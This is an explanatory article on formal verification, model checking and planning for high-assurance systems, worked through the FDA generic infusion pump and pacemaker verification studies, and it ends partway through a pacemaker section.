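# Formal verification and PDDL for high-assurance systems, and why they are hard to scale to complex real-world environments

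## What a formal guarantee consists of

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely written requirement. Engineers use it mainly for high-assurance systems, such as medical devices, spacecraft and the innermost layer of an operating system. Failure in these systems could do serious harm, so regulators or buyers want strong evidence of correct behaviour before use. In the neighbouring field of automated planning, a program called a planner takes a description of a world and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. The standard notation for such descriptions is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

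Either method can give a guarantee that no amount of testing can, but the guarantee is relative to a model that somebody has to build. For a device with a handful of functions, the model may take a few pages. For a robot in a hospital, or an AI agent that takes on whatever its user types, it is far from clear how much the model would have to cover. Much of the difficulty in scaling these methods starts with this problem, as a very small example shows.

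### A pump with four states

An infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein through a thin line, might be required to stop when the line is blocked. Nobody can prove anything about this requirement while it is stated only in English.

A proof needs a formal model, which is a mathematical description of a system or of the part of the world it acts in. This one has two on/off variables, *blocked* and *running*, and therefore four states. Time passes in steps of, say, a tenth of a second. If *blocked* is true now, the controller makes *running* false at the next step; otherwise it makes *running* true. The rule for the line is looser and allows *blocked* to be true or false at the next step, whatever it was before. This rule is a tiny environment model, the part of a formal model that describes what lies outside the system, which in other cases would be the patient, the hardware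 or the users. The rule is deliberately loose because a proof covers more situations when it relies on fewer assumptions about the outside.

A proof also needs a specification, the precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The obvious candidate is "*running* and *blocked* are never true together". The model violates it. Start with a clear line and a running motor, and let the line block: for one step the motor pushes against the blockage, because the controller can react only at the next step. No controller that waits for a blockage before reacting could do better. So the engineer has to go back and settle for something weaker, that whenever *blocked* is true at one step, *running* is false at the next. In the notation of temporal logic, a logic with operators for time, this is

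always (blocked → next (not running)).

The proof only has to check eight transitions, because each of the four states has two possible successors, one with the line blocked and one with it clear. Four of the transitions start with *blocked* true, and the controller's rule makes *running* false at the end of each. The other four start with *blocked* false, so they cannot break the specification. The specification therefore holds in every run of the model, however long.

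"Proved safe" means only that this model meets this specification. The proof doesn't show whether a tenth of a second of pumping against a blockage can hurt a patient, which is a medical question. But without the specification, there would be nothing to prove or refute. *It Takes a Village* (2025), a paper on specifications for network protocols, repeats computer scientist Tony Hoare's remark that a program without a specification "cannot be incorrect, it can only be surprising."

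A tester would instead build the pump, pinch the line at various moments and watch the motor. If the line can be blocked or clear at each step, a run of 20 steps has just over a million possible histories, and a run of 60 has more than a billion billion. The tester samples a few of these. As *Intent Formalization* (2026) notes, testing checks a specification against finitely many inputs, so a program that passes every test may still fail on an input nobody tried. Neither method replaces the other, because verification covers every run of the model, while pinching a real line also tests the pressure sensor, the plastic and the inertia of the motor, even if nobody modeled them.

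### Searching and arguing

Model checking automatically explores all reachable states of a model to see whether a property can fail. The program starts from the initial state, works out every state that can follow, then every state that can follow those, and records the states it has visited. It stops when it finds no new states. If it finds a violation, it prints the path that led there, called a counterexample. For the pump's original specification, that path has two states. Clarke, who helped invent the method in the early 1980s, called these traces "extremely useful for finding obscure errors in complex systems" in *Model Checking*, the abstract of a talk at a NASA symposium. He named the state explosion problem as the method's main drawback.

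A model with n independent on/off variables has 2ⁿ states, which is 1,024 for ten variables and about a billion for thirty. A program that checks a million states a second would take 18 minutes for thirty variables and more than 36,000 years for sixty. Numeric variables increase the count even faster. Adding a 32-bit counter for the dose delivered so far would take the pump model from four states to about 17 billion. Tripakis (2019) calculates in *State explosion* that a program whose only variables are three 32-bit integers has 2⁹⁶ states, which is more than 10²⁸.

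Lecture slides from the Chennai Mathematical Institute list several remedies for state explosion: compact data structures, leaving out variables that do not matter to the property (abstraction), splitting the system into parts, and exploring runs only up to a fixed length. Some of them weaken the guarantee. A search up to length 50 does not rule out a violation at step 51, and leaving out a variable is another modelling decision that can be wrong. Clarke held that the explosion is inevitable in the worst case, though he saw considerable progress on kinds of system that are common in practice.

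Proof assistants, which are programs such as Isabelle, Rocq and Lean, avoid the enumeration. A person (or, increasingly, an AI system) writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the rules of logic. For the pump, if *blocked* is true at step t, then by the controller's rule *running* is false at step t + 1, as the specification requires. This proof doesn't involve the dose counter, so it holds whether the counter has four billion values or infinitely many. But somebody has to find the proof. Church and Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every statement, a history that *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) retells, and for serious software the search has often taken experts years.

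### Plans

Suppose a nurse has a blocked pump and can stop the motor, flush the line or start the motor. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Flushing requires the motor to be off and makes the line clear, and starting the motor requires a clear line. These general rules form the domain. A planning problem combines one situation with a goal. Here, the line is blocked and the motor is on, and the nurse wants a clear line and a running motor. A planner searches combinations of actions and returns a plan, which in this case is to stop the motor, flush the line and start the motor again.

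*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) groups PDDL planners with model checkers and program verifiers as tools that can guarantee the correctness of a plan. Planners closely resemble model checkers. A planner searches for a path to a goal and a model checker searches for a path to a violation, so a counterexample is in effect a plan for reaching the violation. Both searches suffer from state explosion, and both depend on an explicit model of what actions do, which somebody has to write in advance. If flushing sometimes fails to clear a line and the domain leaves that out, the planner will return the same three steps, which will be a correct plan only for the domain as written.

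### Three questions to put to any proof

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes software development as a loop in which someone revises a program until an evaluator, anything from a test suite to a proof checker, accepts it against written requirements and under a model of the environment. An accepted program can still fail because it breaks the requirements in some run the model allows, because the requirements differ from what people want, or because the model differs from the world. A valid proof rules out only the first of these.

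A sound proof doesn't establish that the specification or the model is right. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world, nobody can generally certify that these two gaps are closed, and developers can only keep narrowing them with evidence from use. *Who Verifies the Builder* (2026) divides the work similarly, leaving the specification to human approval and the model to evidence from the running system.

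A proof's correctness depends on its trusted base, which is everything the proof relies on that is not itself proved. Designers of proof assistants try to keep this base small. In Lean, the tools that search for proofs can be complex without adding to it because, as the manual *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains, they only produce arguments for the kernel to check. The kernel can still have soundness bugs, which let it accept false statements. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaborative proof effort in Lean, calls such bugs "rare but not entirely non-existent".

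In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs within a week. Either one let a malicious program get Lean's kernel to accept any statement as a theorem. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Ramana Kumar found the second, according to *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) in the same reference. Kumar's bug worked even against the procedure that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources. An independent checker did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated bug in that checker.

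A larger trusted base has more places for errors. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted base. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, shows how this can make a false proof possible. For a one-byte slice at an extremely distant position in a text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code gave the whole text. Any statement can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault, and Lean's command for listing a proof's assumptions showed the added reliance on compiled code.

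The software newsletter Computer Things calls a bug in the prover "so much rarer than every other way verified code goes wrong", and the July exploits took deliberate effort. That judgement assumes the proof's author is honest, though. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious ones and recommends stricter checks for high-risk cases. Even after the strictest check, the user still has to trust that the logic is sound, that the checking tools work correctly and that a person has read the theorem correctly.

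For running software, the trusted base also includes the compiler, the runtime (the support code underneath every program in a language) and the hardware. For example, the file compression program lean-zip comes with a Lean proof that decompressing the compressed form of any data under one gigabyte returns the original. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes 105 million runs in which an AI agent fed the program malformed inputs. The testing revealed no memory faults in the verified code, but it did reveal one in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean proof about a running program depends on. It also revealed a way to crash the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, for which nobody had written a specification.

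A system can meet its specification without doing what people wanted. If the specification for a pump's controller requires only that the motor be off after every blockage, a controller that never starts the motor meets it. The specification must also require the motor to run when the line is clear, which is easy to overlook because everyone who reads it has a working pump in mind. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the same kind of example from programming. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

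The benchmark by Amster and colleagues includes 182 small programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, in which the formal contract does not match the English requirement. All 182 pass verification, but the benchmark was designed to include only faulty programs that pass, so the figure does not estimate how often such errors happen. It does show that a successful proof does not indicate whether the contract matches the requirement. Amster and colleagues then tried to catch the mismatches automatically. One language model translates the contract into English without access to the requirement, and another compares the two texts. The method scored between 88 and 93 percent across four formal languages, where the score is the average of the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it caught. This makes it useful as a filter, but the error rate is high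 enough that a person still has to read the specification of a high-assurance system.

Mathematical statements have this problem too. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) ran automatic checks on published collections of Lean theorem statements and found 4,833 warnings and 399 proven defects. The faults it checks for include statements that are provably wrong and statements that are true for an empty reason, in the way that a pump that never runs is safe.

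A proof about a model applies to the real system only if the model matches the world. In the model, the pump's controller reads *blocked* directly. A real controller reads a pressure sensor, so the model implicitly assumes that the sensor is always right and never late. If the sensor sticks at "clear", the motor will push against a blocked line, even though the theorem is still true of the model.

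An engineer can model the sensor as a separate variable. If the model allows the sensor to be wrong at any time, the specification fails, and the engineer has to add an assumption, such as that the sensor is never wrong for more than five steps in a row. The engineer can then prove only a weaker claim, that a lasting blockage stops the motor within six steps, although the motor may start again if the sensor errs again. The five-step limit is a claim about hardware, so only measurement can support it.

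*An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems*, by Fonseca and colleagues, reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that coordinate many computers (abstract quoted in Jones, 2017). Faria (2017) cautioned that the number alone might mislead, and quoted a passage from the paper on where the bugs were. They were in the specifications, the connecting code and the auxiliary tools, where verified parts met other components. More than eight months of work found none in the verified protocols themselves. By far the largest group came from wrong assumptions about how neighbouring components behave. This suggests that the proofs were more reliable than the models around them, though three research systems are a small sample.

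Krentsel and colleagues point out that even an accurate model becomes outdated as software, hardware and operating procedures change. Suppose the pump's maker switches to a softer tube, in which pressure builds up more slowly, so that the sensor detects a blockage two seconds later than before. The controller's code is unchanged and its proof still checks, but the model behind the proof no longer matches the pump.

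## An infusion pump: from known hazards to checked software

From 2005 through 2009, manufacturers carried out 87 recalls of infusion pumps to address safety problems, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In the same years, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps. *Toward the model-based development of a GPCA reference implementation* (Lee, 2011) lists software defects among the most common types of problem, and *Demonstrating that medical devices satisfy user related safety requirements* (Harrison, Masci and colleagues, 2014) puts the deaths in the reports at 500 or more. An adverse event report doesn't establish that the pump caused the harm. The problems appeared across many manufacturers and pump types.

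FDA published the recall figures in *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010), a white paper released the same month as its draft guidance for pump manufacturers. By then, some of FDA's software researchers had been working on the problem with the University of Pennsylvania for several years. Their Generic Infusion Pump project aimed to identify the hazards common to all infusion pumps, along with their causes and control measures, at a level of design the university describes as independent of any particular hardware. The researchers concentrated on the patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump, which delivers pain medication at a steady background rate and lets the patient press a button for an extra dose, called a bolus. The generic version is the GPCA pump.

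Arney, Jetley and colleagues (2007), in *Formal Methods Based Development of a PCA Infusion Pump Reference Model*, described how formal methods could help a regulator. Experts would build one reference model of a generic pump, verify it once against safety requirements, then generate tests from it and run every manufacturer's software against them. Most manufacturers avoided formal methods as too complex and time-consuming, and under this plan they wouldn't have to prove anything themselves. But the guarantee for each product would be weaker, because it would rest on tests.

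### From a hazard to a sentence

Arney and colleagues drew a diagram of the pump and its surroundings and listed what could go wrong with each element. They added hazards from safety standards and from published evaluations of pumps on the market, and collected requirements from patents and from discussions with hospitals. They could do this because pumps had been in use for years and their failures were well known.

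Some hazards translate into arithmetic. If air gets into the line, the pump has to stop before the bubble reaches the patient, so the time it has to stop must satisfy

T_stop < V_tubing / (S_pump + T_pump × S_pump),

where V_tubing is the volume of the tubing, S_pump the pump's maximum speed and T_pump the tolerance on that speed. With tubing that holds half a millilitre, a top speed of 100 millilitres an hour and a tolerance of 10 percent, the pump has about 16 seconds. The requirement should hold for the smallest tubing anyone might attach, which is a fact about the hospital's supplies that no examination of the code will reveal.

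Other hazards, such as a pet pulling on the tubing at home, are harder to turn into requirements. The pump can detect that fluid has stopped arriving but not that a pet caused it, so Arney and colleagues wrote no separate design requirement for misuse and relied on locked controls and the alarms for air and blockages. To prevent overdoses, they required the pump to deliver a bolus only if doing so would not take the total above a preset maximum and enough time had passed since the last one.

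Nobody can prove such a list complete. Arney and colleagues thought the best evidence of completeness came from building a working system from the requirements, because doing so usually reveals gaps. That is sensible engineering practice, but an unlisted hazard will not appear in any later formula, so the model checker will not check for it.

The project published its hazard analysis and prose requirements as *Generic Infusion Pump Hazard Analysis and Safety Requirements Version 1.0*. The GPCA version has 97 requirements, including one that is easy to trace to a working pump: "The pump shall issue an alert if paused for more than t minutes." The value of t is left open so that the requirement can fit many products. Two papers interpret the requirement's purpose differently, although they share several authors. Harrison and colleagues took it to protect against a clinician being interrupted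 while entering data and leaving the pump unattended. Masci, Curzon and colleagues (2013), in *Verification of interactive software for medical devices*, took it to protect against inadvertent changes to the settings.

### From a sentence to a formula

Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011), in *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, carried the requirements through to a prototype. Their tool was UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. With the names slightly shortened, the pause alert became

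(InfusionPaused and x1 > MAX-PAUSED-T) → Alrm-TooLongInfusionPause.

Here x1 is a clock and MAX-PAUSED-T is the chosen value of t. The arrow means "leads to", so whenever the left side becomes true, the right side must eventually become true. The formula sets no deadline, so an alarm an hour late would satisfy it. Any guarantee of a prompt alarm has to come from the timing limits in the model.

It is easy to lose part of a requirement when translating it from English into a formula. Arney and colleagues wrote that when pressure on the patient's side of the pump is too high, the alarm must be active and the pump must stop, but the formula they printed beneath that sentence includes only the alarm. Their formula for air bubbles includes both. Kim and colleagues' example formula for the rule against giving a bolus during an alarm covers only the alarm for an unknown drug. Amster and colleagues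 tried to catch such mismatches with language models.

Kim and colleagues also openly changed some requirements to fit their model. One required an alarm to sound when the calculated volume in the drug reservoir falls to a given level. The model did not include the calculation, so they proved instead that the alarm follows once a "low volume" signal is set. Another required the pump's self-test to take no longer than t seconds. The model had no details of the self-test, so they proved that an alarm follows if the test takes longer. Both new versions are reasonable, but they guarantee less than the originals.

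### The model and the check

The FDA's reference model consists of two state machines. One detects alarm conditions from the sensors. The other, the State Controller, takes the pump through a self-test, a drug check, dose programming and the infusion itself. Kim and colleagues modelled only the State Controller, which has more than 50 states and 100 transitions and reacts to about 50 user events and hardware conditions. They translated it into timed automata by hand, because no tool existed to do this, and aimed to reconstruct its general functions without copying every detail.

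The reference model had transitions for timeouts but no time limits to trigger them. The team took the limits from the safety requirements and wrote them into the automata. So when UPPAAL confirmed that a long pause leads to an alarm, it partly confirmed that the team had copied the requirement correctly. The check still had some value, because in a machine with 100 transitions some other event could have prevented the alarm, and UPPAAL explored every combination.

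The environment model was as unconstrained as the one for the blocked line in the four-state pump. It could send any input at any time and accepted every output, so the results hold for any button presses and hardware events. (Arney and colleagues had included a patient, though only as a source of button presses whenever the medication level fell below a pain threshold.) But the model starts from the signal that a blockage has been detected, and leaves out the sensor and the alarm-detecting machine that produce it.

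All 20 of the team's formulas held in the final model, but only after Kim and colleagues made several changes to its states and transitions. For example, the requirements call for repeated alerts whenever the pump is waiting for input, but the State Controller had no way to produce them for some inputs. They did not regard this as an error in FDA's model, since the user interface might have handled the alerts. The documents did not specify which component was responsible, and the team found this gap by attempting the proof.

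### From the model to a working pump

A second tool, TIMES, turned the verified automata into C code. Kim and colleagues relied on it to preserve the model's behaviour, which made the code generator part of the trusted base. TIMES generates code for closed systems, in which every input comes from another part of the model, whereas a pump gets its inputs from people and hardware. Kim and colleagues therefore had to remove the simulated environment, but in the generated code it was too entangled with the controller to remove safely by hand.

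Kim and colleagues therefore changed the model before generating the code. They replaced each communication with the environment by a shared variable. When the patient presses the bolus button, separate handwritten code checks whether the pump is in its normal infusing state. If it is, the code sets the variable to true; otherwise it ignores the request. The controller resets the variable after dealing with the request, so that one press can't count twice. They also had to write code to supply the clock. They argued that all this preserves the model's behaviour, but did not give a machine-checked proof. They called this separation of system from environment the most error-prone aspect of the approach.

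The prototype used the motor, buzzer and sensors of a second-hand pump and ran the generated code under Linux. For testing, the team connected it to a separate computer that could send it any input and observe its outputs. To test the pause alert, they first had to get the prototype into its paused state. They found the necessary inputs by using the model checker UPPAAL to check the claim that the model could never reach that state. UPPAAL produced a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that led to the paused state, and the team fed those inputs to the prototype. They then waited longer than t minutes and saw it enter the alarm state.

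Kim and colleagues wrote that this result "proves" conformance, which is too strong a claim for a single run. The result was good evidence that the handwritten code, the operating system and the motor controller worked together during that run.

### The other 77 requirements

The 20 verified requirements are about a fifth of the total. Kim and colleagues sorted all 97 as follows.

| Number | What the team could do | Example |
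|---|---|---|
| 20 | Write a formula and verify it in the model | Alert after a long pause |
| 23 | Write a formula, but not check it, because the model lacked detail | After a fault, stop at once without completing the current pump stroke |
| 31 | Check only on the finished pump | Put a date and time on every log entry |
| 23 | Neither, because the wording was too vague or concerned the pump's surroundings | Keep interruptions of the flow "minimal" at low rates |

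A more detailed model could have moved the 23 unchecked formulas into the top row, but it would have had more states to explore. Checking the rule about pump strokes, for instance, would require states for the parts of a stroke. For the vague requirements, someone must first decide, for example, how large an interruption still counts as minimal, which depends on the drug and the patient.

The grouping of 31 requirements that the team could check only on the finished pump is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Kim and colleagues put the rule that the flow rate for a bolus "shall be programmable" in that group. Masci, Curzon and colleagues formalised the similar rule for the pump's main flow rate, though only as a single undefined term, "flow rate programmable", that each manufacturer would fill in. Harrison and colleagues went further and proved, for the keys of a particular pump, that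 if the desired rate is above the displayed rate, pressing the "up" key makes the desired rate minus the displayed rate smaller.

The theorem proves only that the "up" key increases the displayed rate, because the desired rate appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. It doesn't establish that a nurse can get closer to the rate she wants. A pump on which one press took the rate from 10 to 1,000 would satisfy it. Harrison and colleagues said that they had simplified the requirement for illustration, and the full version, in which some sequence of presses reaches any permitted rate, would take a longer proof. Almost any sentence can be formalised if people accept a weak enough formula, so readers learn little from a count of formalised requirements unless someone checks the formulas.

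### Typing 100.1 into a real pump

A verified controller can prevent an overdose only if it has the right limit, and a clinician has to type that limit in. In *Formal Verification of Medical Device User Interfaces Using PVS*, Masci, Zhang and colleagues (2014) examined how a real pump handled its number keys. They had the source code for the user interface but did not identify the pump, which was no longer sold in the United States. They studied a C++ class of about 2,000 lines, while a modern pump may contain more than 100,000 lines of code, according to the FDA.

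The team translated the code by hand into the language of PVS, a proof assistant. Their model tracked the text on the display, the number the pump had registered, whether it had registered a decimal point, how many decimal digits followed, and whether the pump was in an error mode. One property they tried to prove was that the pump never silently ignores the decimal point key. After someone presses the key, the pump must have either registered the point or entered the error mode.

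The proof failed. The pump accepted numbers up to 1,200 but only whole numbers from 100 upwards, and the programmers had enforced this by making it ignore the decimal point key once the display reached 100. If a nurse types 100.1, the display reads 100 after the first three digits, and the pump ignores the point. When the nurse types the final 1, the pump multiplies the displayed number by ten and adds the new digit, which gives 1,001. This is within the permitted range, so the pump gives no warning, and its setting is ten times the intended value.

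The same code had three related faults:

- The pump rejected 200.1 with the message "HIGH", because it had read the number as 2,001. A user who knows that 200 and 201 are both acceptable might conclude that the pump is broken.
- It accepted 9.9.1, an obvious typing error, as 9.91.
- It registered 10.09 as 10 and dropped the last digits without telling the user.

Each rule in the software makes sense by itself, but the rules cause trouble in combination. To find such combinations, the analyst groups the pump's states. One group might contain all states with a number below 100, no decimal point and no error. PVS works out symbolically which group each key press leads to and checks the property there. The analyst continues until no new groups appear. A path through the groups then gives a sequence of keys to try on the device.

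Masci and colleagues had no access to the library code that the class used, and they completed only part of the proofs, so their work could not have shown that the interface was correct. Showing that it had no faults would also have depended on every line of the translation. The faults they reported can be tested without the proofs or the translation, because anyone with the pump can type 100.1 and check the display in seconds. The team confirmed all four faults on the device, and then saw similar behaviour in a pump from another manufacturer.

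The key sequences were also useful for testing devices other than the original pump. *Human-Computer Interaction and the Formal Certification and Assurance of Medical Devices*, by Curzon, Masci and colleagues, describes an informal survey of equipment, much of it in a large hospital, in which researchers typed in sequences already known to cause trouble. Through the survey and their hazard analysis, they found more than 30 software design issues with potentially serious clinical consequences, in nine devices from six manufacturers. Most of this work required people who knew which keys to press, but no theorem proving. The hospital asked the researchers for a training video.

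### Models built from the outside

Researchers outside a company often lack access to its source code. Harrison and colleagues built their model of the Alaris GP, a commercial pump, by hand from user manuals, simulations and the device itself. To keep model checking feasible, they restricted quantities such as the infusion rate to whole numbers from 0 to 7. Even so, checking each property took about 90 minutes on an ordinary computer. They switched to PVS for the details of number entry, which need the full range of values.

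Harrison and colleagues proved the pause alert property for this pump as well. Their version states that if the pump is switched on but not infusing, and the time since the last user action exceeds the limit, the top line of the display shows a call for attention. The proof uses induction to show that the statement holds when the pump starts and that no permitted action can make it false. The real pump also sounds an alarm, which the model omits. They considered the alarm easy to add, but without it the theorem covers only the displayed text, which a nurse in the corridor cannot see.

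The team again learned from a failed proof when they tried to show that a user can undo any change to a number by pressing the opposite key. On the Alaris, pressing "up" at 99.9 gives 100, but pressing "down" then gives 99, because the step size is 0.1 for numbers below 100 and 1 for numbers from 100 up. They had to add so many conditions to make the theorem true that they thought it gave users little assurance. The manufacturer later removed the inconsistencies in a firmware update.

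A model built this way can differ from the product, so it needs testing too. Harrison and colleagues compared sequences from the model checker with the pump's behaviour, and also generated a simulation that people could operate. Both methods cover only the sequences that somebody tries. Masci, Curzon and colleagues had a related problem with another commercial PCA pump. Their first attempt at a proof in PVS failed because the model allowed impossible situations, such as a pump infusing while switched off. The proof succeeded after they added conditions to the model to exclude these situations. This is normal practice in theorem proving, but each added condition is a new claim about the device, and a wrong one could hide a real fault.

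Masci, Curzon and colleagues also needed FDA's help to interpret the wording of the requirements. One requirement was that "clearing of the pump settings and resetting of the pump" must require confirmation. Read literally, "and" might mean that confirmation is necessary only when a user does both. FDA confirmed that it meant "or". A programmer would probably have guessed right, but someone formalizing the requirement in a proof assistant has to ask which meaning is intended.

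### What a proof is worth to a regulator

FDA treats infusion pumps as medium-risk devices. A manufacturer usually has to show, through 510(k) clearance, that a new pump is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. According to Masci, Curzon and colleagues, FDA received more than 5,000 such applications a year and had 90 days to review each, while a typical submission ran to tens of thousands of printed pages. Reviewers examined only documents, not the product. A short theorem that a computer can recheck has clear appeal under these conditions. The reviewer would still have to judge whether the formula expresses the requirement and whether the model matches the pump, and Masci and colleagues expected manufacturer and regulator to negotiate both points during the review.

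No FDA document on pumps requires such a proof. FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), the final version of the 2010 draft guidance, was announced in December 2014 (Federal Register, 2014) and is headed "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations". FDA's older guidance on software validation, which Harrison and colleagues quote, relies on testing, inspections, analyses and other verification tasks throughout development. On its page about pump software research, FDA describes its oversight as focused on the development process and system-level testing. It also recommends model-based methods there and invites manufacturers to adapt the generic pump models. A company could therefore bring a pump to market without using formal methods, although the agency's researchers encouraged them and the guidance allowed them.

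The international standards take a similar approach. ISO 14971 covers risk management, in which a manufacturer identifies hazards, controls the risks and checks that the controls work. IEC 62304 sets out the activities of a software life cycle, from requirements to maintenance. Neither requires mathematical proof, but a manufacturer can use a proof, alongside the usual records, as evidence that a particular control works.

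A proof about a pump fits naturally into the safety assurance case that FDA asks for in its guidance. RAPS's *Tired of problems with infusion pumps* describes this as a structured argument that supports each claim about the device with reasoning and evidence. Suppose the claim is that someone will notice an unattended pause. The argument might be that the controller raises an alarm after t minutes, that the alarm reaches a person, and that t is short enough to be safe for the patient. The UPPAAL result supports the part about the controller, provided other evidence shows that the code matches the model. The other parts need tests of the buzzer, observation on a ward and medical judgement.

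Laying out the argument this way makes it harder to overlook what the proof does not cover. The University of Pennsylvania (2012) developed a reusable pattern for such arguments from the GPCA work, and its slides include the question "Where are the gaps?" about the result. According to the PRECISE Center, the university's group behind the prototype, development supplies evidence for the safety case, and the engineers return to the implementation when the safety case has gaps.

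FDA clears a medical device on the basis of a whole submission, and a proof could be at most one piece of it. The phrase "certified by formal verification", which people sometimes use for medical devices, is wrong for the pumps in these studies. The GPCA pump was a research prototype, and researchers analysed the commercial pumps only after other people had designed and built them. Harrison and colleagues stated in 2014 that product developers were not using these techniques. Simpler tools had more success. FDA reported that manufacturers were increasingly adopting static analysis, which automatically searches source code for particular kinds of error, such as writing beyond the end of a block of memory.

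Formal methods have a more definite role in civil aviation. DO-333, a supplement to the main standard for airborne software, explains how developers can count formal analysis towards objectives that would otherwise require reviews or tests. Developers have to justify the method and its assumptions, and must still do some testing on the real hardware. This lets an aircraft manufacturer work out in advance which tests a proof might replace. Pump manufacturers have no comparable list, so they have to make that case to the reviewer themselves.

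## A pacemaker: why the patient has to be modelled too

The environment model for the infusion pump could send any input at any time, which was enough for checking an alarm. It is not enough for a pacemaker, because the device and the heart affect each other. The device senses heartbeats and sends pulses that cause new beats, which affect what it senses next. A pacemaker can therefore follow its specification exactly and still hold the heart in a harmful rhythm, which a model of the device alone cannot reveal.

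In a healthy heart, tissue at the top of the right atrium produces an electrical signal at regular intervals. The signal makes the two upper chambers, the atria, contract. It pauses at the atrioventricular (AV) node while blood fills the two lower chambers, the ventricles, then spreads through them and makes them pump the blood out. With age or disease, the signal may start too rarely or fail to get through, and the heart beats too slowly. A dual-chamber pacemaker has one lead in the right atrium and one in the right ventricle. Through each lead it can sense a beat, or deliver a pulse if a beat is overdue.

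In *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker* (2012), Jiang, Pajic and colleagues modelled such a device and checked the model with UPPAAL, the model checker that Kim and colleagues used for the pump. They worked from a specification and algorithm descriptions released by the manufacturer, Boston Scientific, but did not have the product's software. *Safety-Critical Medical Device Development Using the UPP2SF Model* (Pajic, Jiang and colleagues, 2014) reports that the software for an implantable pacemaker runs to more than 80,000 lines of code.

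### Timers as automata

A timed automaton, the kind of state machine that UPPAAL checks, has locations, edges between them, and clocks that all advance at the same rate. An edge can have a guard, a condition on the clocks that must hold before the automaton can take the edge, and taking the edge can reset clocks to zero. A location can have an invariant, a condition that must hold for as long as the automaton stays there. Automata can also signal each other so that several of them take edges at the same instant.

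A state of the whole model consists of a location for each automaton and a value for each clock. Clocks take real values, so there are infinitely many states. UPPAAL therefore explores them in groups, each described by inequalities on the clocks.

The automaton that paces the atrium shows how guards and invariants work together. Its clock t restarts at every ventricular beat. The waiting location has the invariant t ≤ 850, in milliseconds, so the automaton must leave by then. The edge that sends the pulse has the guard t ≥ 850, so the pulse cannot come earlier. Unless the device senses a beat first, it sends the pulse exactly 850 ms after the last ventricular beat.

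Jiang and colleagues built the pacemaker from five such automata, with typical clinical values:

| Timer | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rate interval | 1,000 ms | Sets the longest gap between ventricular beats (60 beats per minute) |
| Upper rate interval | 400 ms | Sets the shortest gap between a ventricular beat and the next ventricular pulse (150 beats per minute) |
| Atrioventricular interval | 150 ms | Sets how long the device waits for the ventricle after an atrial beat |
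| Atrial refractory period | 100 ms | After a ventricular beat, stops atrial signals from triggering a ventricular pulse |
| Atrial blanking period | 50 ms | Just after a ventricular beat, makes the device ignore atrial signals completely |
| Ventricular refractory period | 150 ms | After a ventricular beat, makes the device ignore further ventricular signals |

The 850 ms in the atrial automaton is the lower rate interval minus the atrioventricular interval. If the atrium has not beaten within that time, the device paces it, waits another 150 ms for the ventricle to beat, and paces the ventricle too if it does not. The last three timers filter out noise and echoes of the device's own pulses.

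### Two rate limits

Any pacemaker of this kind has to satisfy two basic requirements. The ventricle must never go more than 1,000 ms without a beat, and the device must never pace the ventricle within 400 ms of the previous beat. The upper limit applies only to the device's own pulses, since a pacemaker cannot slow down a heart that is racing by itself. With the names changed for readability, the formulas are

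A[] (SecondBeat → t ≤ 1000)

A[] (PaceAfterBeat → t ≥ 400)

where A[] means "in every reachable state of every run". SecondBeat is a location in a monitor, an extra automaton that listens to the model without affecting it. The monitor resets its clock t at one ventricular beat and enters SecondBeat at the next. UPPAAL then searches for a reachable state in which the monitor is in SecondBeat and t is above 1,000. A similar monitor measures the time from a beat to the next ventricular pulse. UPPAAL found no violation of either formula.

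For this check, Jiang and colleagues used what they called a random heart model. In it, each chamber has an independent generator that can produce a beat at any time after its last one. The model therefore covers every sequence of beats that the device could sense, including many that no heart could produce. It also prevents a pacemaker that never paced from passing the lower-rate check. If the heart never beat again, SecondBeat would never be reached and the formula would hold. But the random heart can also beat after 1,001 ms, and UPPAAL would report that run as a violation.

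The monitor counts every pulse the pacemaker sends to the ventricle as a beat. If the lead has come loose and the pulse no longer makes the muscle contract, the formula still holds even though the ventricle is not beating.

Doctors program the timers for each patient, but the 2012 study covered only the combination of timer settings in the table. *Closed-loop Verification of Medical Devices with Model Abstraction and Refinement* (Jiang, Pajic and colleagues, 2013) extended the check to all 8,000 possible combinations.

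### A loop through the heart

Endless-loop tachycardia can start when a ventricle beats early. The signal from that beat may travel backwards through the heart to the atrium, where the device senses it and cannot distinguish it from a normal atrial beat. After 150 ms, the device paces the ventricle, as its specification requires. The signal from this pulse also travels backwards, the device senses another atrial beat, and the cycle repeats.

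In the team's heart model, the backward trip takes 150 to 200 ms. Adding the device's 150 ms wait would make a full cycle 300 to 350 ms long, so the upper rate timer stretches it to 400 ms. The heart then beats 150 times a minute, even if the patient is sitting still.

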